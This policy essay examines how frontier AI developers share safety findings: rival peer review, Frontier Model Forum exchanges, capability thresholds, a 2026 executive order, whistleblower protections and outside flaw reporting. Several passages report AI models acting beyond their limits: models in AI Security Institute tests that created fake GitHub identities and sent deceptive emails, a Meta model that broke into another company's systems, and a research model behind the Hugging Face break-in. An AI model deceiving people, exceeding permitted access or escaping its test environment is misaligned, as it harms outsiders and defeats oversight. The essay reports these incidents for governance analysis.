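In an interview published on 23 July 2026, Elon Musk suggested that leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, and give each other a week or two of early access to new models. According to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the government would act only if a company flagged a problem that the developer was not fixing. This would go well beyond the agreement between members of the Frontier Model Forum, who share information but do not give each other access to unreleased models.

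On 14 September, Musk suggested that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies use a shared "test harness", a common set of safety tests that they could run on each other's systems. *Elon Musk’s AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) quotes him as saying that developers would no longer be grading their "own homework".

Competitors would make good testers because they understand how frontier models work, have the computing power to run large tests, and are motivated to find faults in a rival's product. A shared harness would also help standardise tests, which OpenAI concluded in 2025 would make future exercises easier.

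However, the same rivalry makes their judgement hard to trust. A company could exaggerate a problem to delay a competitor's launch. Perhaps more likely, companies would be lenient with each other, since a company that criticised a rival might soon have its own model tested by that rival. Publishing the test results would discourage both, but Musk's proposal, as reported, does not specify who would see them or what finding would justify an alarm.

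Early access also carries commercial and security risks. A tester could learn what a rival's next product can do before customers see it, and could save the outputs to train its own model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already trying to stop Chinese competitors from copying their released models, so they are unlikely to offer those competitors unreleased ones. Strict query limits would reduce the risk, but would make testers more likely to miss rare misbehaviour.

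Musk preferred competitors to government officials as judges of whether a model was fit for release, because he thought officials without deep technical knowledge would find this difficult. This is a fair concern about many agencies, but the UK's AI Security Institute identified 19 out-of-scope events in a test it described to OpenAI as routine. Government testers can evidently find problems that matter, and unlike competitors, they don't sell a rival model.

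Companies could get some of the benefits of peer review from a jointly funded body, without handing unreleased models to direct competitors. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested an industry-funded body with federal oversight that would test models before release, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned a standards body of their own. Either body might miss problems during training or internal deployment, when there may be no planned release to review.

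### Companies outside the Forum

Amazon and Meta joined the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, according to the Forum, which still had only those six members in June 2026. Musk's company, xAI, was not a member in July, Quiroz-Gutierrez noted. If another developer had found a flaw affecting xAI's models that summer, it could have warned the company directly or published the finding, but the Forum's agreement did not provide a way to share it with xAI.

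The absence of Chinese developers matters more than it did when the Forum began. By the start of August 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was performing at the frontier level, and its developer had released the weights for anyone to download, modify and use (Axios). A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model or repair every copy after someone finds a flaw, so a warning is most useful before release, when the developer can still delay or change the model.

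Bringing these companies into the existing agreement would be difficult. Members use it to exchange information about suspected copying by Chinese competitors, and they could hardly discuss their detection methods in front of the companies they suspect. Legal uncertainty is another obstacle. Meserole asked the government for clearer guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

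A political agreement could make cooperation easier, but in September Ruberry (2026) reported in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* that experts thought a sweeping AI deal was unlikely when President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the following week. Companies could start with something smaller, such as sharing warnings about models that escape their test environments. These warnings would help a Chinese developer check its own systems without revealing how American companies detect copying.

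In May, the Frontier Model Forum was still working on its plan to include other frontier developers in the exchange and was exploring ways to share information with governments. Its *FMF Information Sharing* page lists the May brief as its latest update, and that brief names no outside company that has taken part.

Each new participant would make the exchange more useful but also harder to keep secret. Attackers can use a working jailbreak, so a leak from any recipient could expose every model that is still vulnerable. Existing members might also become less candid, particularly if they doubted that newcomers would share their own failures. The Forum could send outside companies general warnings first, and the more dangerous details once they had shown that they could protect that information. This would be slower than full membership, but it would at least warn a company such as xAI before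 someone used the same flaw against its models.

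## Telling governments about dangerous capabilities

A developer's own tests can show that a model is dangerous long before it harms anyone. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets members warn each other about such results. Governments learn of them through other channels. Nearly all of these are voluntary, and most depend on a capability threshold. A threshold can work as a trigger because the company sets it, and plans its response, before it has a finished product to launch.

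### From a test result to a notice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

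A test result passes through several hands:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best available tools. They have already set the scores that would suggest the model has reached a threshold.
2. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
3. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for deeper tests, which may involve outside experts.
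4. If the model has crossed it, the group reviews the planned safeguards and recommends whether to go ahead.
5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.
6. When OpenAI releases the model, it publishes the results and its reasons, leaving out what it considers too sensitive.

None of these steps requires OpenAI to tell a government. The group bases its judgment on the scores, the quality of the tests, and any other evidence it has.

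On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI could tell the public this quickly, more than three weeks before it confirmed the finding, because it asked only whether Astra might have reached the threshold. The company also promised to work with "relevant government agencies" on testing Astra, but did not name them or say whether they had learned of the finding before the public did.

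The case also shows how much depends on the people who apply a threshold. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August it had not yet done so, and it paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI could defend this partial pause because it had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, and because the new requirements may have been the safeguards that the framework calls for. It did not explain in its announcement which of these reasons applied.

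### What four companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* set similar thresholds. None of the four companies promises in these documents to notify a government every time a model reaches a threshold.

| Company and version | When it would tell a government | Key words | What the company decides |
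|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No general promise. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic will pass on the most worrying threats and its policy recommendations | "share this content with policymakers" | Which policymakers, when, and in how much detail |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | No general promise. It would consult officials about models with dangerous nuclear or radiological abilities | "in consultation with appropriate US government actors" | Which officials, and whether they see test results |
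| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | When a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" | Whether the risk qualifies, what is relevant, and whether sharing would help |
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | After regular assessments of the risk from internal use; sooner after an exceptional jump in capability | "as appropriate, provide relevant authorities with a summary" | Whether a summary is appropriate, and how big a jump counts |

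Google DeepMind comes closest to promising to tell governments about a dangerous capability, and it lists what it might share, including test results and plans for reducing the risk. Because the company would not release a model if it judged the remaining risk unacceptable, this provision matters mostly for models that it keeps in-house or whose safeguards fail after release. When deciding whether a release is acceptable, the company may also consider whether rivals already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards. It could therefore approve a dangerous model partly because others are just as dangerous, and might then see nothing to report. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

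Meta's promise is broader in that it covers internal use and does not depend on a threshold. It resembles the duty in California's law to send the state summaries of risks from internal use. The words "as appropriate", which Meta also uses about reporting critical incidents, make it hard for outsiders to check whether Meta has kept the promise. In August 2026, after one of Meta's models broke into another company's systems during a test, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) had to write to Meta to ask whether it had notified any federal agency and, if so, when and with what information.

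If a model still in testing can help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, it would probably reach a threshold in all four frameworks. If the model's safeguards hold up in tests, OpenAI would publish the finding at release. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, but it has to include an unreleased model only if the model raises greater risks of misalignment or automated research, so weapons risks alone would not require it. Google DeepMind would have no unmitigated risk to share, and Meta might mention the finding in a summary for the authorities. All four companies could keep their promises even if a government first learned of the capability on launch day.

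The law may require more than these frameworks do. Anthropic and OpenAI both cover their legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) says that its document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how its practices fit California's law and the European Code of Practice. But the summaries of internal risk that the state laws require don't replace a clear promise to report a particular test result.

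### Thresholds that move

Each company writes its own thresholds and can change them. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with plans for itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. This is a serious argument about pausing, but it doesn't apply to notification, because a company can tell a government what it has found and keep working.

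Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research twice since then. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In July Anthropic clarified that the second test measures the overall pace, so the threshold would not be met if AI made research dramatically faster while other factors slowed it by as much. Anthropic said it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and acknowledged that this has been hard to define. A government that relied on the second test for a warning could miss a large change in how the company works.

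Even a stable threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two honest companies could therefore reach different conclusions from the same results, and only the company that concluded its model had crossed the threshold would have something to report.

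OpenAI's thresholds may change too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI wrote the same day that the revision would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. The announcement did not mention notifying governments. Three weeks later, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Such a law could require OpenAI to send governments notices that it has not promised to send.

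### Governments that test for themselves

Testing agreements let a government look for dangerous capabilities without waiting for a company to report them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first US agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST, which houses CAISI, described the terms in "U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing and Evaluation With Anthropic and OpenAI". The institute would get access to major new models before and after their release, do research with the companies and suggest safety improvements, but it had no power to block a release.

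The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models that companies make available to it. After tests in July 2026, it warned the companies about their own models. The tests had produced the 19 unauthorised actions that it described to OpenAI in August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sent deceptive emails to real people.

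The institute gave the models internet access during the tests without important cyber safeguards, and it is now building stronger network controls and live monitoring. Testing agreements also depend on what companies share, because an institute can't examine a research model that the developer never mentions.

### The order of June 2026

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added another voluntary route. It gave officials 60 days to develop a threshold for "covered frontier models" and a framework through which developers could submit them. The threshold concerns only advanced cyber capabilities, so biological capabilities alone would not make a model covered.

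A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, who use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer than the partners for access.

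The order also created a clearinghouse through which companies and the government can coordinate their search for software flaws and the release of patches. The clearinghouse gives developers a place to send flaws their models find, but does not require them to report how good the models are at finding flaws.

According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days for the review, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Trump called off a signing planned for 21 May. He told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China (PBS, *Trump signs executive order*).

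### What is secret

Officials have not published the framework they wrote under the order, although the order itself is public. The White House presented it to leading developers on 4 August, and a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework". The public does not know the threshold, which models have crossed it or who the trusted partners are. The order classifies the process for measuring cyber capabilities, and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

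Nolan pieced together some of the contents from other news reports and people familiar with the process. Covered models are closed, meaning the developer doesn't publish the weights. They also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, though one source said the framework did not clearly define either term. During the review, the government would keep detailed logs of access to the model, and employees' use of it would be limited. Nolan took the limit on employees to include the developer's own staff, which would make it one of the few limits on internal deployment in any of these schemes.

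Some secrecy makes sense, because attackers could learn from a published cyber test what the government can detect, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. But a company has to ask the government to find out whether its model is covered, and by asking it reveals that the model may be dangerous. The companies' own thresholds are public, but each company decides whether its model has crossed one.

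Choosing the NSA adds to the secrecy. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA has the expertise to judge hacking ability, but the public will rarely learn how it reached a decision. Lori Trahan, a House co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan's newsletter that the work belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

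The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry Washington. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit versions as close to launch-ready as possible, so the framework might not cover models that a company never intends to release, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### How voluntary access turned into pressure

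In April, Anthropic announced a leap in the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to release the model generally because of it. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The order would later encourage companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and limit releases in much the same way. "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

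On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare describes both cases in "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026). In August, Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street had also called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

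The order appears to rule this out, stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls without relying on the order. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not use the disclaimer to get its models back.

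"Licensing" still isn't quite the right word. A licensing system normally has published criteria, a set procedure and a way to appeal, and companies here have had none of these. The Commerce Department also acted more than seven weeks before the White House presented the framework, so it can't have been punishing Anthropic for refusing to join. Two interventions are too few to show that every developer needs permission, and makers of open-weight models seem to face nothing similar.

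Lawfare's description is roughly accurate, though, for the developers of the most advanced closed models. After watching a rival lose its two best models for 19 days, they are unlikely to treat the next government request as optional. The law firm Taft had already predicted in June, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, that taking part might become an industry norm. These developers now face some of the burden of a licence without knowing what they must do to get one.

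### Whether companies will still report

A company that expects a warning to delay its product has much the same reasons to test less and investigate slowly as a company with a legal duty to report. It can also describe a worrying result as uncertain. The framework's timing strengthens these incentives because, by the time a model is nearly ready to launch, the company has announced dates and promised it to customers, so an unwelcome finding is most disruptive then.

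A company that stays silent also takes a risk, because the government may discover the capability itself. Whether reporting is safer for the company depends on how the government treats those that come forward. If one report in five led to a restriction, and half of the companies caught hiding a capability faced the same restriction, silence would be safer unless the government had a better than 40% chance of finding out. If only one report in twenty led to a restriction, reporting would be safer once that chance exceeded 10%. These figures are hypothetical, but the government can raise the real chance of discovery by testing more models itself, and lower the real chance of restriction by going easier on companies that report early.

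So far the pressure has not stopped the leading companies from reporting concerns. OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra three days after the White House meeting, when it had good reason to expect government attention. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government, before the public, about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography. But these examples come only from companies that spoke up, and nobody can count the findings that others kept to themselves. Both companies also worked closely with government testers already, so they may have assumed officials would learn of the results anyway.

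A mandatory rule would remove part of the problem, since a company would no longer single itself out by reporting. Anthropic has proposed government testing modelled on aviation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute also found that OpenAI, in its proposal for national rules, set out in detail how federal law would override state laws but said far less about how to measure capabilities, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing. A developer needs those details to know when it has to report. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a notice alone can lead to a restriction. If officials had to confirm a dangerous capability with their own tests before limiting a release, a company would risk less by reporting an uncertain result early.

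## Concerns raised by employees and outside researchers

If a developer decides not to warn the government about something it found, employees who know about it can take their concern past their managers to the board or a regulator. Outside researchers can report flaws in the models they have access to, but they can't test a model that never leaves the company, so warnings about internal deployment depend almost entirely on staff.

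### An employee's report, step by step

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI believes the company is testing a new model without enough monitoring. OpenAI's (2026) policy on raising concerns, published in January, encourages her to start with ordinary discussion, for example in research or launch meetings. If that fails or she is uncomfortable with it, she can go to the Compliance team or use the company's Integrity Line. The line accepts anonymous reports, and Compliance can send her questions through it without learning who she is.

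California's SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous reporting process. The table compares OpenAI's promises with the law's whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces.

| Step | OpenAI's policy on AI safety concerns | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Anyone who works for OpenAI or provides services to it | "Covered employees", whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents |
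| Anonymity | Available through the Integrity Line | Large developers must offer it |
| Who reads the report | Compliance, with subject experts | The company decides |
| When the board sees it | If Compliance escalates it | At least every quarter, except for any director it accuses |
| Feedback | Notice when the review ends | Monthly updates on the investigation and any action |
| Going to an authority | At any time, without telling OpenAI | At any time, with reasonable cause for concern |

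OpenAI's policy lets more people file concerns than the law does, but it commits the company to less once they have filed. Compliance checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, but does not formally investigate the safety concern. If senior executives have heard an engineer's argument and gone ahead anyway, Compliance could close the case without judging whether their decision was right. It may refer the case to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board, but the policy doesn't define when it must.

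OpenAI makes firmer commitments on reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge them within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, promises an update within 30 days. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counts these deadlines among the main improvements in the revised policy, but they apply only to misconduct. Intentional breaches of OpenAI's AI safety policies count as misconduct, so if the engineer can identify such a breach, she would do better to report that than a dangerous practice.

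The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, found that OpenAI's policy does not mention the monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or regular notice of employees' rights that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, and the law applies whether or not the policy mentions it. But employees who don't know about the monthly updates are unlikely to ask for them.

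Anthropic published a narrow whistleblowing policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Employees and board members can report anonymously, and apparently outside research partners can too. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern the officer. Anthropic also committed to internal and external reviews of whether it follows the policy.

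Anthropic's anonymous channel is tied to its framework, so an employee who fears a danger that the framework does not address needs another way to report it. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a general forum for safety suggestions and an emergency system for harmful uses of its services. If Anthropic drops a promise from the framework, as it did in February with its promise to pause development, staff can no longer report breaking that promise as a breach of the framework.

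In January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had yet to publish their whistleblowing policies, according to AIWI.

### What the law protects

SB 53 bars a developer from punishing a covered employee for making certain disclosures, or using a contract to prevent them. The employee can report to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over the employee or the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53's rules for frontier developers, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee doesn't have to report internally first.

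*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, finds it unclear who counts as a covered employee under the California law. The term could mean a few people on a safety team or anyone with a role in information security. Other employees are protected when they report violations of the law, but not when they report a danger that is legal. Contractors are protected in neither case, although developers often hire them to test models. Early drafts of the bill included contractors and board members, but the final amendment removed them, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

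LawAI also objects to the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An employee who foresaw 49 deaths might have no protection, whereas New York's existing whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. Few engineers could estimate a new model's potential death toll well enough to know whether it met the threshold.

If an employee sues over retaliation, she has to show that her report probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This rule helps employees because an employer's motives are hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, a few weeks after she opposed a product launch and warned about risks to children.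 OpenAI denied any connection and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she rejects. SB 53 might not have helped her, because child-safety concerns about a product probably fall well short of a catastrophic risk.

The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much about every ten minutes, so a lawsuit for damages is a stronger deterrent.

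Employees also have reason to be careful about reporting internally. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. In 75% of successful cases in 2021, the whistleblower had gone to the employer first, but such whistleblowers accounted for 95% of documented retaliation cases. The two figures cover different groups, so they allow only a rough comparison. If the groups were the same, whistleblowers who went to their employer first would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of those who did not. Part of this difference is to be expected, because employers are unlikely to retaliate against whistleblowers they don't know about.

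Reporting to a regulator may be safer, but it may not lead to action. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a company's conduct is dangerous but legal, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

Congress was considering stronger whistleblower protections in August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who warn of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Employees would not have to foresee 50 deaths to be protected. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which included contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions.

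Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of these proposals. They are advocates (Koch leads AIWI), but they make a good point that courts have experience applying the bill's wording, because federal law has long used it to protect government employees. The defence bill offered the best chance of a vote, because Congress treats it as essential. However, Duball reported that Congress was still at an impasse over AI legislation at the end of September and that President Trump still opposed a federal law.

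### The warnings at OpenAI

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that they worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The unnamed employees said that the company then added no security measures. The New York Times, which saw the messages, published the story on 29 September, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries part of it.

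OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He acknowledged that the company needs to improve its security work faster. His reply appears in a Chinese summary of the story by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*.

The executives answered the warning but put the schedule first. An anonymous hotline might not have changed that. Under the January policy, Compliance would have asked whether the right people had made the decision with enough information, and it could have concluded that they had. SB 53's quarterly reports could have brought the complaint to the directors, but they cover only what employees submit through the company's formal process, not emails to executives.

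Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished the two employees. Whistleblower law protects people who raise concerns, but it does little to make executives act on those concerns.

It is unclear whether better monitoring would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI later admitted gaps in its monitoring, which suggests that the employees had identified a real weakness. But on-call staff let the June run continue despite an alert, so they might have dismissed another one too.

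*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that by 16 September OpenAI was introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally. The process would address the problem in the emails only if someone other than the executives responsible for the release schedule could order a delay.

### A public resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on social media in early September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

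Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said more senior employees were more worried. Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose story MPR News published as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

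The resignation is weak evidence about whether Anthropic's internal channels work. Coxon reportedly objected to both companies' strategy, and the news accounts do not describe a mishandled report. A reporting channel is most useful when decision-makers lack information, but Coxon said that people at Anthropic already understood the danger. Staff who disagree with the strategy have other options, such as open letters. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed one calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

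Going public can have a much larger effect than an internal report. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention to AI risk in the following days. But going public can carry more legal risk. SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include journalists or the public. OpenAI's policy treats leaks to the media as misconduct, and OpenAI (2026) said when announcing it that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Someone who resigns with a general warning is therefore safer than someone who shows a reporter internal emails, although the emails give outsiders much more to check.

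### Flaws that outsiders find

The New York Times also spoke to independent security researchers who had found bugs in OpenAI's systems. Some bugs let them view employees' internal communications, and others would have exposed the company's code and users' chat logs. The researchers said OpenAI initially disregarded their reports. Pusateri said the company acts promptly on the vulnerabilities researchers submit. Neither side appears to have published dated records of each report and repair, which would show who is right.

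Software companies and researchers usually handle security bugs through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the company privately, the company repairs the flaw, and the finder publishes the details afterwards, often on an agreed date. Flaws in a model's behaviour are harder to handle this way, because the same prompt may trigger the flaw on one attempt and not on the next, and retraining may not remove it completely.

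To address these difficulties, Shayne Longpre and other specialists in machine learning, security and law proposed a standard flaw report in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). The report would identify the system and version, describe the flaw and the conditions in which it appears, and estimate its severity and how common it is, so that a developer could reproduce the problem and decide how urgent it is.

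They also proposed a coordination centre to pass reports to everyone affected. This would matter most for a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, because the finder may currently have to contact each company separately. Anthropic, for example, accepts reports of jailbreaks and other safety issues by email. A member of the Frontier Model Forum can warn the other members, but a developer outside it may not learn of the jailbreak until the finder publishes. The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange could pass on some of these reports, although it would concentrate on security incidents and near misses.

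If one company repairs its model quickly and another does not, a coordination centre would have to decide how long the finder should wait before publishing the flaw. Publishing early would expose the slower company's users, while an unlimited delay would remove much of the pressure to repair the flaw.

Researchers who test models without permission can also get into legal trouble. A company's terms of service may forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards, and the company can close the researcher's account or sue. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes some unauthorised access to computers a crime. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. That policy does not prevent private lawsuits, and it may not cover testing whether a model gives dangerous biological advice.

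Longpre and colleagues therefore asked companies to adopt safe harbours, which are promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. Each promise would bind only the company that made it, so a researcher testing five companies' models would need one from each. SB 53 does not protect outside researchers. LawAI notes that even the firms that evaluate models for developers have no protection under it from retaliation if they report a problem.

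OpenAI launched a safety bug bounty in March 2026, in addition to its programme for security flaws. The new programme pays for reports of problems such as agents that an attacker can hijack with planted text, leaks of proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways around account restrictions. It does not cover general jailbreaks, although OpenAI runs private campaigns on particular dangers, including biological ones. A researcher who reports a jailbreak that works on many companies' models may therefore earn nothing from this programme.

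## Confidentiality and competition law

Companies withhold much more than information about unrepaired flaws, sometimes only to protect their own interests. Even when they want to share information, antitrust law limits what they can safely tell each other, because it forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition.

### Four reasons for secrecy

OpenAI's internal record of the Hugging Face break-in could contain all the main kinds of secret. Details of how OpenAI trained the research model are trade secrets. The flaw in the package service would have been useful to attackers until JFrog repaired it. Employees' emails warning executives about poor monitoring could help someone who sued the company. Precise measurements of the model's hacking ability could interest a foreign intelligence service.

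| Reason | What is withheld | From whom | What can reduce the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Training methods, model designs, plans for products | Rivals, and the public because rivals read what it reads | Limits on use; redaction |
| Help to attackers | Working jailbreaks, unrepaired flaws | The public, and companies that might leak them | Delay until repair; aggregated reports |
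| Legal liability | Ignored warnings, failed safeguards | Regulators, the public and possible plaintiffs | Exemption from public-records law; protection from penalties for those who report |
| National security | Results of cyber and weapons tests, weaknesses in widely used encryption | The public, foreign governments and staff without clearance | Briefings for cleared experts; redacted public versions |

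A company can show a secret to someone who could profit from it if there are limits on how that person may use it. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement, for example, allows members to use each other's warnings only for safety and security. Redaction suits documents meant for the public. California's SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they must publish. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and they must keep the full version for five years.

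Aggregated reports give totals and trends without naming companies. This protects confidentiality well for common events such as jailbreaks, but poorly for rare ones. If only one developer's model broke into a hospital's computer systems in a given year, removing the developer's name would do little to hide its identity.

Redacting reports is a poor way to address developers' fear of liability, because the embarrassing facts are often the ones a regulator most needs. SB 53 instead exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from California's public-records law, so journalists and rivals can't obtain them from the state through a records request. The law does not guarantee a lighter penalty for a developer that reports its own failure.

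In the United States, a pilot who breaks an aviation rule by mistake can report it within ten days to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator will then generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. A similar rule for AI could protect a company that promptly reported a near miss, while leaving anyone its model had harmed free to sue.

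### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps data secret on the internet and proves who sent a message. Researchers at both companies found them while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when".

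*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private conversations began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI, the federal centre that tests frontier models, that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

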